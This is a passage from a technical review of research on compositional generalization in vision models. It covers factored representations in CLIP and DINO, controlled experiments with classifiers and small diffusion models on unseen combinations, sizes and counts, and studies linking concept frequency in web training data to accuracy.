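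Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, asked what a representation must look like for classifiers trained in the usual way on some combinations to succeed on all of them. The usual method, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, tends towards the classifier with the widest margin between classes. The paper also requires that each picture get the same probabilities whichever adequate set of combinations is used for training.

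For concepts with two values each, these requirements force the representation to be linearly factored, with a change in one concept at right angles to a change in any other. Conversely, any representation with both properties meets the requirements. The right angles matter because if going from blue to orange moves the vector in nearly the same direction as going from square to circle, the widest-margin classifier can confuse the two changes.

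CLIP needs something like this because it compares a caption's single vector with every kind of picture. The vector for "a photo of a person" has to match pictures that are common in the training data, such as a cat sitting on a person, and uncommon ones, such as a person sitting on a cat.

The theory requires identical probabilities, which the paper calls an idealisation. The theory also assumes that the part of the model producing the vectors stays fixed while only the classifier is retrained, whereas developers train CLIP's encoder once, on one dataset.

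### Training classifiers on chosen combinations

To find out whether networks learn such representations by themselves, Uselis and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers from scratch. They used image collections in which they knew and controlled every property: handwritten digits in different colours, rendered objects of different sizes and colours, hearts of different sizes and orientations, invented shapes in different colours, and animals against different backgrounds. In each collection they chose two concepts, gave each n values and showed each value in k combinations, using the linked arrangement from their proof. Position, background and other properties varied freely. The classifier was usually a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with one output per concept.

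In the basic test, n was 3 and k was 2, so training covered six of the nine combinations. Accuracy on new pictures of seen combinations was close to 100%. Uselis and colleagues report that it fell by 27% to 95% on the three unseen combinations. For the coloured digits, accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78%.

That leaves roughly 22%, which is worse than the 33% expected from guessing among three digits. This makes sense given the training data. Each colour appeared with two of the digits and never with the third, so a network could use the colour to rule out a digit and still be right on every training picture. On the unseen combinations, the digit it ruled out was always the correct answer.

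Networks often performed very differently on the two concepts in a collection. In every collection, performance on at least one concept fell by only 3% to 17%, while performance on others collapsed. For the colour of the rendered objects, for example, the drop was 17%. An average over both concepts can therefore hide a network's failure on one of them.

### More images or more combinations

When Uselis and colleagues used four times as many images of the same combinations, accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60% to 80% lower than on seen ones.

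This result is weaker than it looks, because the paper gives the setting as n = 3 and k = 1. If so, each colour appeared with only one shape, and a network could not have learned from the training images which of the two was the colour. By the argument about linked combinations, no number of extra images would have helped. A repeat on MPI3D, a set of photographs of real objects, is better evidence that quantity alone doesn't solve the problem. It used k = 2, where the seen combinations are linked, and more images still brought no benefit.

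Covering more combinations did help. On coloured digits, with 60,000 training images each time, accuracy on unseen combinations rose from 66.0% when training covered 40% of the combinations to 95.1% when it covered 80%. A vision transformer, a newer type of network, rose from 71.0% to 94.5%. On the invented shapes, the ResNet scored only 80.1% even with 92% coverage. A transformer trained on 60,000 images of the shapes scored 66.0%, and one trained on 120,000 scored 57.3%.

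Adding more values per concept also improved the results, even when the number of combinations per value stayed the same. Sethi and colleagues found that image generators trained on chosen combinations respond similarly, as did *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026).

### Three phases

Uselis and colleagues then examined the vectors inside the trained networks. They checked whether the concepts were decodable, meaning that a fresh linear classifier trained on all the combinations could read them from the vectors. They also measured how closely the vectors matched a sum of concept vectors, using R², which is 1 for a perfect match. Their results fall into three phases, depending on combination coverage:

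| Combinations in training | Decodable by a fresh classifier | Structure of the vectors | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 10% | less than 80% | tangled | about chance |
| 25% to 75% | about 100% | partly linear | 60% to 80% |
| more than 75% | about 100% | R² above 0.8, concepts nearly at right angles | above 90% on most collections |

The paper's summary starts the middle phase at 10%, so the range between 10% and 25% is uncertain. The phases come from comparing separate networks trained with different coverage, not from following one network through training.

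In the middle phase, the information needed to recognise an orange square is already in the vectors, but a classifier trained only on the seen combinations can't use it reliably. Training it on all the combinations would fix this, but that would require pictures of the unseen ones.

In theory, a model with a linearly factored representation needs to see only two combinations per value to recognise the rest, however large the grid. But in the experiments, the networks learned a strongly factored representation only when they saw more than three quarters of the grid. If the same held for web data, where most combinations are missing, the theorem would be of little practical use.

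However, the thresholds may not carry over to larger grids. In most of the collections, n was at most 14. Raising n while keeping k fixed lowered coverage but increased accuracy on unseen combinations. Accuracy therefore depends on more than the percentage of combinations covered, and a model that learns thousands of concepts may need to see a much smaller share of their combinations.

### What is favourable and what is artificial

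Uselis and colleagues deliberately gave the networks an easy task. Most pictures contained a single object, and the networks had to recognise only two concepts. Both outputs shared one network, to encourage reuse of features. The researchers saved a version of the network after each pass through the training data and kept whichever did best on the test combinations. Developers can't do this in practice, because they don't have pictures of the missing combinations. Because these choices favoured the networks, the failures are more convincing, but the successes show performance only under the best conditions.

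Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, removed some of these advantages. They trained more than 5,000 image classifiers on six datasets, with three to six properties to recognise, and chose which versions to keep by their accuracy on held-back pictures of seen combinations. An answer counted as correct only if every property was right. The models still largely failed to recognise unseen combinations.

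The models did worse when more of the combination was new. For example, a small blue cube might be absent from training. In an easier test, training includes small blue balls, small red cubes and large blue cubes, so every pair of the cube's properties has appeared together. On two of the six collections, most models got nearly all such cases right. In the hardest test, training contains no small blue things, no small cubes and no blue cubes, and the same models struggled. Most could evidently pass the easier test by memorising pairs of properties without separating them. A picture described by many properties can therefore be easy to recognise even when the full combination is new.

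An ordinary network scored 24.7% in the hardest test on CLEVR, a collection of rendered scenes. Giving each property its own first layer raised this to 54.3%, but the network's builders have to know the properties in advance, which they can't do for pictures from the web.

The tests so far mostly used one object per picture. Kapl, Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, used rendered scenes with three to six textured objects each. They defined an object by its properties, such as shape, size and material, and kept 20% of the possible objects out of training. They then trained networks to answer questions about the scenes using vectors from pretrained image models.

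They kept the training set at 40,000 images and roughly halved the number of kinds of object in it at each step. With vectors from DINOv2, a model trained on images without captions, and the larger of two question-answering networks, accuracy on scenes with unseen objects in one collection fell from 85.4% to 70.3% and then to 55.4%. Accuracy on familiar kinds of scene, the ordinary test score, rose over the same steps because fewer kinds of object were easier to learn, so relying on that score alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about unseen objects.

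Kapl and colleagues also tried replacing the image vectors with the true properties of every object. The question-answering network then got nearly every question about unseen objects right when trained on the most varied set, but its accuracy fell notably with less variety. Poor vision therefore can't explain all of the loss, because the network that reads the vectors also becomes tuned to the combinations in its training data. This is relevant to multimodal language models, which also pass image vectors to a second network to answer questions. Using one vector per object helped when training variety or computing power was limited, by up to 12 percentage points with the smaller network, but the gain mostly disappeared with the larger one.

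In all these designs, a combination is either well represented in training or completely absent, whereas many combinations in web data appear a few times. These controlled tests therefore don't show how much a handful of examples would help.

### Pretrained models have part of the structure

CLIP and the DINO models were trained on very large and varied collections, so they may already have learned a factored representation. Uselis and colleagues (2025) tested this by following their proof. They estimated the vector for each concept value from two combinations, then used these vectors to classify the unseen combinations. If the representations were perfectly factored, accuracy would be 100%.

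In every collection, the best model exceeded 90% on at least one concept, and every model exceeded 90% on the backgrounds of the animal pictures. CLIP did best on colours and DINOv2 on shapes, sizes and orientations, but no model was close to perfect throughout.

A second test measured how accurately a new classifier, trained on the models' vectors for some of the combinations, recognised the rest. The table gives results for the invented shapes in 14 colours, first with a linear classifier and then with a small neural network.

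| Pretrained model | 25% of combinations, linear | 25%, small network | 93%, linear | 93%, small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 59% | 55% | 79% | 82% |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 60% | 67% | 80% | 92% |
| DINO, large transformer | 68% | 70% | 86% | 95% |
| CLIP, large transformer | 61% | 64% | 76% | 84% |

Pretraining therefore doesn't remove the need for varied combinations. A new classifier using CLIP's vectors did much better when it was trained on more of the grid, even though CLIP itself had been trained on hundreds of millions of images. The test puts CLIP at some disadvantage, though, because abstract shapes made by joining random points are unlike anything people photograph and caption.

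All the pretrained models did better in these tests than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, but Camposampiero and colleagues found that pretrained networks generally did worse. They used networks pretrained on ImageNet, which is far smaller than CLIP's training data, and retrained the whole network on the new task. Uselis and colleagues used larger models and left their vectors unchanged. Either difference could explain the disagreement, and retraining may well overwrite useful structure.

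Uselis and colleagues (2026) measured this structure directly in CLIP, its relative SigLIP, and DINO. Sums of concept vectors accounted for 40% to 60% of the variation in the models' vectors, against 12% to 42% for the random baseline. Changing different concepts moved the vectors in directions nearly at right angles to each other. The average cosine between these directions was 0.09 to 0.12, where 0 is a right angle, compared with 0.32 in a network with random weights.

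*When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) found that a network with random weights preserves the compositional structure already present in its input, which probably explains why random networks have any such structure. Any network's representations of simple pictures that vary in regular ways will therefore look partly factored, so what matters is how far a trained model exceeds this baseline.

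Models with more linear structure were also more accurate on unseen combinations. The researchers trained classifiers on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. The relationship held in three collections, and also when captions were used as classifiers. It is a correlation across models, so the better models may be better at both. But it agrees with the theory's prediction, and developers can measure linear structure without knowing the training data.

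### Training CLIP on chosen styles

All these experiments with controlled training data used plain classifiers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, controlled the training data of CLIP itself. They varied the class of object, such as penguin or tractor, and the style of picture, such as photograph, clipart, sketch or "quickdraw", a very crude doodle. They held back 15 of 345 classes in one style and tested whether CLIP could recognise, for example, a sketch of a penguin after seeing photographs of penguins and sketches of other things. The model always had to choose among all 345 class names.

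The table gives accuracy on the held-back classes for models with about half a million training pairs, averaged over three runs.

| Training data | Clipart | Sketch | Quickdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 20.3% | 19.5% | 0.8% |
| Photographs and every other style, but not the tested one | 27.4% | 30.1% | 4.8% |
| Photographs, and the tested style for other classes | 17.1% | 19.2% | 2.0% |
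| Every style, with the tested style only for other classes | 27.6% | 28.1% | 1.7% |
| Every style, with the tested style for all classes | 36.6% | 44.3% | 51.5% |

Variety of style clearly helped with clipart and sketches, but even the best result on unseen combinations was well below what CLIP achieved after training on those combinations. The gap closed only gradually as the researchers added pictures of the missing combinations, with accuracy on most styles rising roughly in proportion to the number added.

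Surprisingly, training CLIP on sketches of 330 other classes didn't help it to recognise a sketch of a penguin, and may have hurt slightly (second and fourth rows). Kempf and colleagues suspected that CLIP had learned to favour those 330 classes when classifying any sketch. To test this, they replaced the training sketches with sketches of things that weren't among the 345 possible answers, and accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9%. The replacement sketches came from a different collection, so other differences could have played a part, but removing the overlapping classes step by step also improved accuracy at most steps. This looks like the same error as with the coloured digits, where the networks learned not to predict combinations that were missing from the training data.

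The effect may fade as the base dataset grows. With CC12M, the largest base dataset, models that had seen some sketches or clipart did slightly better than models that had seen none. Kempf and colleagues attribute this to the many sketches and clipart images already in CC12M, which would make the "unseen" styles partly familiar.

On Quickdraw, CLIP recognised 50.7% of the doodles from classes it had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% of those from other classes. The captions often named the style, so Kempf and colleagues tried removing those words. This moved the doodles' vectors closer to those of other pictures of the same things, but accuracy on the unseen classes was only 0.7%. When they traced which neurons mattered most for each class, they found less overlap between doodles and other styles than among the other styles. They conclude that CLIP had learned a separate way of processing doodles,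 so its knowledge of penguins from photographs, for example, didn't carry over. The difference in overlap is modest, and the analysis doesn't prove that it caused the low accuracy.

The results for sketches may explain why CLIP still did well on test sketches in the earlier experiment, after researchers had removed close matches from its training data. Kempf and colleagues think CLIP was combining familiar classes with a familiar style, though they haven't excluded other causes. Their datasets had at most about 10 million pairs because they lacked the computing power for more. Researchers who study CLIP models trained on hundreds of millions of web images have to work mostly with counts of what the data contained.

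## Experiments on drawing unseen sizes, counts and combinations

A classifier only has to pick an answer from a list, so it can be right without having separated colour from shape. An image generator has to produce every pixel, and its mistakes show what it learned instead of the concept. Researchers have studied how far generators can go beyond their training data by training small diffusion models from scratch on pictures whose contents they control.

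### The Visual Generative Lab

The Visual Generative Lab, a set-up from Sethi and colleagues (November 2026), uses a program that draws simple shapes on a canvas of 64 by 64 pixels and records their size, position, rotation, number, shape and colour. The researchers choose which values and combinations of values go into training. The model receives its request as numbers and category labels instead of a sentence, so it can't fail by misreading a prompt.

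Another program scores the results by fixed rules. For size, the drawn circle must overlap a correct one by at least 90%, which allows an error of about 5% in the radius. A position may be off by up to two pixels and an angle by up to five degrees, but a count must be exact. Correctly rendered pictures get full marks under these rules, so low scores are due to the models rather than the scoring.

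The researchers started with one property at a time, using 10,000 training pictures for each. They trained every model three times from different random starting points, or ten times for rotation, and requested 20 pictures per value. They also calculated the score a model would get by always drawing the nearest value from its training data.

| Property | Trained values | New values inside the range | Values outside the range | Copying the nearest trained value |
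|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 100% | 96.8% | 51.5% (±7.5) | 7.1% |
| Position | 100% | 97.4% | 29.7% (±16.8) | 0% |
| Rotation | 100% | 100% | 68.0% (±28.9) | 11.2% |
| Count | 100% | not applicable | 52.5% (±34.5) | 0% |

The fourth column shows that the models did much better than copying, so they had learned something about each property that applied beyond their examples, but not far beyond them.

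### Where the models stop

After training on radii of 5 to 20 pixels, all three size models drew at least half of their circles correctly up to a radius of 24, and all three failed from 27 upwards, where the circles began to look square. The limit moved with the training range. A model trained on radii of 9 to 16 succeeded on radii of 5 to 18, and one trained on 11 to 26 succeeded on 7 to at least 32. The 51.5% therefore averages nearly perfect results just outside the training range with complete failure further out, and would change if the researchers tested different radii.

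Accuracy fell faster for unseen positions, to 49% for circles 4.6 pixels outside the trained area and 11% at 5.8 pixels. The models tended to place distant circles too close to the trained area, and sometimes drew several.

The ten rotation models were trained on arrows pointing at every whole degree from 45 to 315, and they performed almost identically within that range. Outside it, four drew nearly every angle correctly, three were off by 8 to 15 degrees on average, and three by more than 40. The last group drew X-shaped blobs near 0 degrees, the angle farthest from the training data. The models differed only in their random starting point, and neither the training data nor the ordinary test scores distinguished the good ones from the bad. Rotation also had an advantage because the models received each angle as its sine and cosine, which makes the inputs for 359 degrees and 1 degree nearly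 the same.

The count models varied almost as much. One of the three failed on every count outside its range of two to seven, except zero. Another usually drew one, eight or nine circles correctly but drew one to three when the researchers asked for none.

Sethi and colleagues then changed the model's design one choice at a time, and no change helped every property. A U-Net, an older type of network, reached 79.6% on unseen counts but did no better than copying on rotation. A model with about 14 times as many parameters did better on position and count, though its results varied widely between runs, and slightly worse on size and rotation. How the number was encoded mattered more. The model scored 51.5% outside the range with a plain linear encoding of the radius, and 7.1% with a common wave-based encoding.

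### More pictures of the same values

The researchers also increased the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 pictures while keeping the amount of training constant. Accuracy outside the range went from 77.6% to 80.4% for size and from 67.7% to 73.5% for position, and it fell from 81.2% to 64.2% for rotation. All of these changes are within the variation between runs. (The size and position figures are higher than in the table because this test stayed closer to the trained range.)

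The result for count is less informative. This experiment placed larger circles at random positions, and the basic model drew even its trained counts correctly only 54.7% of the time. Because the model hadn't learned to draw five circles reliably, we can't learn much from this experiment about whether more data would help it draw nine.

Models can need a lot of data to learn to count, even when they are tested only on counts they saw in training. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* trained models on rendered scenes of one to ten spheres. With 2,000 pictures, the models were nearly perfect because they had memorised the pictures. With 10,000 or 50,000, they could no longer memorise them all but hadn't yet learned to count, and accuracy fell sharply. It recovered at 100,000. Restricting the spheres to fixed places on a grid made counting much easier at every training-set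 size, which suggests that the models had difficulty keeping many freely placed objects apart. Imbalance between counts in the training data mattered less, since with enough data the models learned the rarer counts too.

### More combinations of the same values

Sethi and colleagues ran the comparison of variety and quantity mentioned earlier on four shapes and eight colours, using training sets of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 pictures. At each size, accuracy on the pairings left out of training rose as training covered more of the 32 pairings. Adding pictures of the same pairings did not consistently improve accuracy.

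They repeated the test with more shapes and colours, always with about 15,000 pictures, and compared the results with k, which here is the average number of training combinations that include each shape. The table also gives the smallest number of combinations that could link every shape and colour into one group. In the theory of recognition, this linking is the condition for extending to unseen pairings.

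| Shapes × colours | Combinations in training | k | Fewest that could link all values | Accuracy on missing combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 8 | 8 | 2 | 11 | 38.4% |
| 8 × 8 | 16 | 2 | 15 | 42.0% |
| 4 × 16 | 16 | 4 | 19 | 59.1% |
| 4 × 8 | 16 | 4 | 11 | 89.6% |
| 8 × 8 | 32 | 4 | 15 | 100% |
| 8 × 16 | 32 | 4 | 23 | 100% |

In the other six settings, k was 6 or more and accuracy was 100%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that k predicts success somewhat better than the percentage of combinations covered, though they can't separate it from the number of training combinations.

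Linking also fits these figures well. In the first and third rows, the training set had too few combinations to link all the values, whichever ones the researchers chose. In the second row it had one more than the minimum, so a random choice could easily have left some values unlinked. Every other setting had combinations to spare and scored close to 90% or better. Some failures at low coverage may therefore come from the data rather than the network. However, the study wasn't designed to test this explanation, and five of the nine settings with combinations to spare, including the last row of the table, had only one training run.

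Accuracy on other pairs of properties also improved as training covered more combinations. For colour and count, the models drew the right number of objects in 38.2% of missing combinations when training nominally covered 25% of the grid, 37.7% at 50%, and 97.4% at 75%. Results at 25% varied widely across the six runs, with a standard deviation of 42 points. Each combination had a fixed number of pictures here, so higher coverage also meant more pictures and more training steps. The clean evidence that variety matters more than quantity comes from the experiments on colour and shape.

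Shape and count were the exception. At 75% coverage, the models drew the right shape in 10.0% of missing combinations and the right count in 46.4%, and neither improved steadily with coverage. The program had drawn the objects in a row with small gaps, but in 79% of the models' pictures, neighbouring objects touched and merged into a blob that matched no shape. Two properties are harder to combine when one affects how much space the other needs. Size and shape had a similar but milder problem: at 75% coverage, two thirds of the size errors were triangles of one particular size that came out about 8% too large.

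*When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* agrees that variety matters but found that quantity can matter too. It used ten-by-ten grids of values and left out up to eight of the ten diagonals, or 80% of the combinations. Accuracy on the missing combinations fell as the researchers left out more, but it rose in every task when they increased the training set from 10,000 to 100,000 pictures. The scenes were more complicated, often with several objects, so the models may have needed more pictures to learn the parts. Colours were the easiest property to recombine, then counts, then the angle between two objects. When the models got a colour or a count wrong, they usually chose a neighbouring value, such as one object too many. Their errors with angles had no clear pattern.

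### One bad value can spoil the rest

In the Visual Generative Lab, requesting a value outside the trained range mostly made only that property inaccurate, as would be expected if the model had learned each property separately. Position was the exception. In a model trained on position and size, requesting a position outside the trained range cut size accuracy from 99.7% to 8.9%, although the requested sizes were all familiar. In a model trained on position and rotation, it cut angle accuracy from 100% to 54.4%. Position accuracy stayed at 100% when size or rotation was out of range.

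The same happened in a model trained on size, position, shape and colour together:

| Request | Size | Position | Shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen combination, all values in range | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Size out of range | 54.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Position out of range | 79.5% | 0% | 32.0% | 100% |

When only the position was out of range, 65% of this model's pictures contained a malformed object that matched no shape. Someone looking at those pictures could easily conclude that the model didn't know what a square was. Sethi and colleagues don't establish why position is special. The effect was weaker or absent at low coverage, where the models had not learned the in-range combinations well.

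### Learning the parts first

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) ran earlier experiments on how these abilities develop during training, reported in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*. Each picture showed a single object that was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. Training included the large red circle and the three objects that differ from it in one property. The model learned to draw these four first. Around the 20th pass through the data, it began to draw the unseen objects that differ from a trained one in a single property. Around the 40th pass, it suddenly began to draw the small blue triangle, which differs from every trained object in at least two properties.

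The researchers' explanation is that a correct picture needs every part to be right, so the chances multiply. Suppose that a model has probability p of learning each ability in any one step of training, that it learns them independently, and that it never forgets one. The probability that it has learned all n abilities after t steps is

(1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

If the model has a 5% chance of learning each ability at each step, then after 20 steps it has a 64% chance of having learned a given ability but only a 26% chance of having learned all three. After 60 steps the figures are 95% and 87%. A score for the whole picture therefore stays low for a long time and then climbs quickly, even though each part improves gradually. In the experiment, the model learned colour last, which delayed the rise in the whole-picture score. The rise looks sudden partly because of the scoring, since an average over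 the three properties rises smoothly. The whole-picture score still matters, because a user who wants a small blue triangle has little use for a small red one.

Okawa and colleagues also trained a model on images in which the only small objects were blue triangles. When prompted for small circles, it drew small triangles. After further training on some of the missing combinations, the model either kept making this mistake or overwrote what it had learned before.

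*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) found that models can have an ability before ordinary requests bring it out. The researchers trained models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. Some runs succeeded after about 8,000 training steps, and others never did. But after about 6,000 steps, the researchers could get small blue circles from every run, either by adding a "blue" component to the model's internal numbers or by requesting an exaggerated blue. Neither method worked before that point, so the methods weren't creating the ability. Another model was trained on photographs of celebrities that included no women in hats. It never learned to draw a woman in a hat from an ordinary request within two million steps, but it produced one when the researchers changed its internal numbers.

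A bad drawing is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the concepts, but it shows that a user who writes an ordinary prompt won't get the drawing they asked for.

In the same experiments, learning speed depended on more than the number of examples. Models learned a property faster when it changed more pixels, so a strong contrast between red and blue was easier to learn than a faint one. Incomplete captions slowed learning. When the researchers removed the word "red" from descriptions of red triangles, the model came to treat redness as part of being a triangle. With enough captions altered, it drew red triangles when asked for blue ones. The researchers compare this to image generators that draw a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one, since few people write that a strawberry is red.

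*Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) followed up with a mathematical analysis of a small two-layer network. It found that error on unseen combinations can fall, rise and fall again early in training, and observed the same effect in text-conditioned diffusion models. Someone who stops training before the second fall could misjudge what the model would have learned.

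### Why some models can combine

Later papers examine what a diffusion model must do internally to handle new combinations. At each step of removing noise, the network computes a score, which is the direction in which to change every pixel. *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (2025) set out a theory in which concepts combine correctly when each one controls its own part of the picture. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, applied this theory to a single model and proved that a model has this structure exactly when its scores are local. Scores are local when the change to each pixel depends only on the pixels and the part of the request relevant to it. If a request asks for objects at top left and bottom right, the second object should not affect how the pixels at top left change.

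Bradley's experiments used rendered scenes with one to three objects, and the models had to place objects at requested locations. Two models had the same training pictures and main network. One received the locations marked on a grid laid over the picture and could draw up to seven objects, while the other received them as a list of coordinates and never got beyond three. Only the first model's scores were local. In a third model, whose requests named only one object's location, forcing the network to be local raised the limit from two objects to nine. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because nothing else changed.

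Many combinations can't be split up by location, though, because a concept like "watercolour" affects every pixel of a picture of a cat. Bradley argues that such concepts could still occupy separate parts of the network's internal representation, and looked for this in SDXL, a large image generator. Two animals caused internal changes that were more alike than those caused by an animal and an art style. The theory would require this, but the result doesn't prove it. Each word influenced all the pixels nearly evenly, and SDXL rarely put a dog, a horse and a cat in their requested places.

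Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, studied the related method of asking a model about each concept separately and adding up the scores. They trained models on pictures of rooms. In one test, the pictures with both objects made up only about 1.7% of each training set. The method sometimes produced a couch and a painting together, but never a couch and a coffee table, and the rooms were often badly warped. Paintings hang on walls, so they rarely get in a couch's way, whereas a table competes with it for the floor. (The evidence from the rooms consists of sample pictures, without success rates.)

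Soiffer and colleagues trace the failures to the learned scores. A network learns accurate scores only near its training examples, and a new combination can lie far from all of them. In a simple two-dimensional test, an existing correction method worked when the researchers supplied exact scores. With scores learned from 10,000 examples, applying the correction more heavily increased the error from 0.39 to 2.82, because it amplified the network's mistakes. They conjecture that no technique applied after training can efficiently solve this for ordinary diffusion models, which is relevant to methods for getting rare images from trained generators. Their theory covers only simple cases. A pelican on a bicycle is closer to the couch-and-table case than to the couch-and-painting case, because the bird and the bicycle overlap and have to fit together.

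### From coloured shapes to large generators

The models in these experiments are tiny and trained on only a few shapes, so their exact limits won't carry over to commercial systems. To check whether the general problem carries over, Sethi and colleagues tested eight pretrained generators that anyone can download, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the much newer FLUX.2 klein. They asked for red circles on a white background, specifying the number, position or size, and for arrows pointing in a particular direction.

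| Generator | Count | Position | Size | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8.6% | 11.5% | 24.6% | 16.4% |
| Shuttle 3 | 49.2% | 61.2% | 16.7% | 31.7% |
| FLUX.2 klein | 58.0% | 89.4% | 16.7% | 74.4% |

None of the eight models did better than chance on size. When the requested diameter grew by ten units, the drawn diameter grew by less than one. On the other three properties, the newest model was far ahead of the oldest, so weaknesses there aren't fixed features of diffusion models. The eight models don't include the strongest commercial generators.

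The probe also can't separate failure to extrapolate from poor learning of familiar values, because nobody outside the companies knows which sizes and counts these generators saw. The failures on size are more likely to come from captions, which hardly ever state how much of the frame a circle fills, than from a shortage of large and small circles on the web. A further experiment in the Visual Generative Lab fits this explanation. When the researchers replaced the numbers with sentences, which the model read through CLIP's text encoder, it still drew every trained size correctly, but its accuracy on sizes in between fell from 96.8% to 13.3%, and outside the range it was zero. This was a single run, but large generators also receive their requests as text, so they may interpolate less well than the main results suggest.

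*When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* reports two results from more realistic pictures that agree with those from the toy shapes. Extra training on 1,500 captioned pictures made Stable Diffusion 3 better at placing objects but worse at counting them, although the training error kept falling on both tasks. The researchers also trained models on rendered everyday objects, such as laptops, that varied in size and partly hid one another, then asked for pairs that had never appeared together in training. Accuracy dropped quickly as they withheld more pairs, and the models often drew only one of the two objects.

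Image generators other than diffusion models may do worse. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025), a diffusion model scored 100% on every combination of three properties of rendered objects. MaskGIT, which builds a picture from a fixed vocabulary of image tokens, scored only 30% on one combination and sometimes reproduced the nearest training example.

Language models also produce tokens, but when they draw in SVG the tokens are code. To draw a circle of radius 25 instead of 20, a language model writes a different number, and to draw nine circles it writes nine lines. The limits on size, position and count are therefore weak evidence about drawing in code. The findings on combinations are more likely to apply, because a language model still has to work out how a pelican's legs meet a bicycle's pedals, which takes more than changing a single number.

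## Web-data studies of single concepts

Researchers can choose every picture that a toy model learns from, but they can rarely do that with models trained on web data. Instead, they mostly take existing models, count how often concepts appear in the training data, and check whether the counts predict the results. Udandarao and colleagues ran the largest study of this kind. They counted how often 4,029 concepts appear in five public sets of captioned images, then compared the counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models trained on four of the sets and 24 image generators trained on the fifth.

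### The log-linear trend

They found that a concept's frequency predicts performance, but on a logarithmic scale: accuracy rises by a roughly fixed amount each time the frequency multiplies by a fixed factor. As a formula,

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(frequency)

where b is the gain from a tenfold increase.

Suppose that a CLIP model's accuracy on a concept rises ten percentage points with every tenfold increase in training pictures of it, and that the model recognises 40% of shoebill pictures after training on 1,000. It would need 10,000 training pictures to reach 50% and a million to reach 70%. The first ten-point gain takes 9,000 extra pictures and the last takes 900,000, which may be more photographs of shoebills than the web contains. Rare concepts need far fewer extra pictures for the same gain, since going from 100 pictures to 1,000 adds as many points as going from 100,000 to a million.

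The invented slope is close to some of the real ones. This table gives the average accuracy of CLIP models on concepts in each frequency range:

| Training set and model | 1–10 examples | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M, medium transformer | 12% | 17% | 27% | 39% |
| CC-12M, medium transformer | 26% | 32% | 46% | 57% |
| LAION-400M, medium transformer | 52% | 57% | 61% | 71% |
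| LAION-400M, large transformer | 59% | 62% | 68% | 77% |

Each tenfold increase adds about ten points on the two smaller training sets and about six on LAION-400M. The line isn't perfectly straight, since the last increase on LAION-400M adds about twice as much as either of the earlier ones.

The rows also show that accuracy depends on more than concept frequency. The medium transformer trained on LAION-400M recognised 52% of pictures of concepts that it had seen at most ten times, by the researchers' count. The same kind of network trained on CC-3M recognised only 39% for concepts with thousands of examples. As with the concepts counted at zero, undercounting and learning from similar concepts may both contribute. Model size also matters, as the large transformer scored five to seven points higher than the medium one in every column.

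The trend held when the models matched whole captions with pictures, when the researchers reworded the candidate captions, and when they tested CLIP variants trained with two modified methods. Udandarao and colleagues conclude that CLIP's "zero-shot" successes depend largely on the test concepts having been in the training data. They have no theory of why the relationship is logarithmic.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

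A frequent concept is also more likely to have training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures, and those lookalikes might explain the higher accuracy. To check, the researchers started from a version of LAION-400M that others had cut to 200 million images by removing duplicates. They took out the 50 million images most similar to ImageNet's test photographs and analysed a CLIP model trained on the remaining 150 million. Accuracy dropped substantially but still rose with concept frequency. Lookalikes for the other 16 recognition tests may have remained in the training data.

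The trend also appeared in SynthCI-30M, a set of 30 million machine-made pictures and captions whose mix of concepts differs from the web's. The trend is therefore unlikely to come from a peculiarity of web captions.

Neither check accounts for differences between the tests. The 17 recognition tests range from ten possible answers to a thousand, and if common concepts tend to come from the easier tests, frequency will seem to matter more than it does. Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, avoided this problem by looking within ImageNet, where the model always chooses among the same 1,000 classes. They counted only captions, in LAION-400M and its larger successor LAION-2B, but matched captions to classes more carefully. ChatGPT listed synonyms for each class, and a second language model discarded captions that used the word in another sense,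 such as "tiger shark swimming in water" for the tiger.

Accuracy again rose with concept frequency. CLIP models scored 60% to 80% overall on ImageNet but under 10% on more than ten of its classes, including the night snake, one of the rarest. OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's MetaCLIP, whose training data are private, showed a similar pattern. Parashar and colleagues found the same trend in eight other tests.

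### The long tail

These results matter because most concepts are rare. In all the datasets that Udandarao and colleagues examined, the distribution of concepts is long-tailed, meaning that a few concepts appear extremely often and more than two thirds appear at frequencies that are negligible relative to the size of the dataset. Largely the same concepts are rare in each dataset, so combining web collections mostly adds more examples of concepts that are already common.

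The long tail doesn't depend on how people write captions. In *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ignored the captions and used a program to sort the images in DataComp, another public web collection, into 50,000 groups by similarity. Some groups held more than a million images and others fewer than a thousand.

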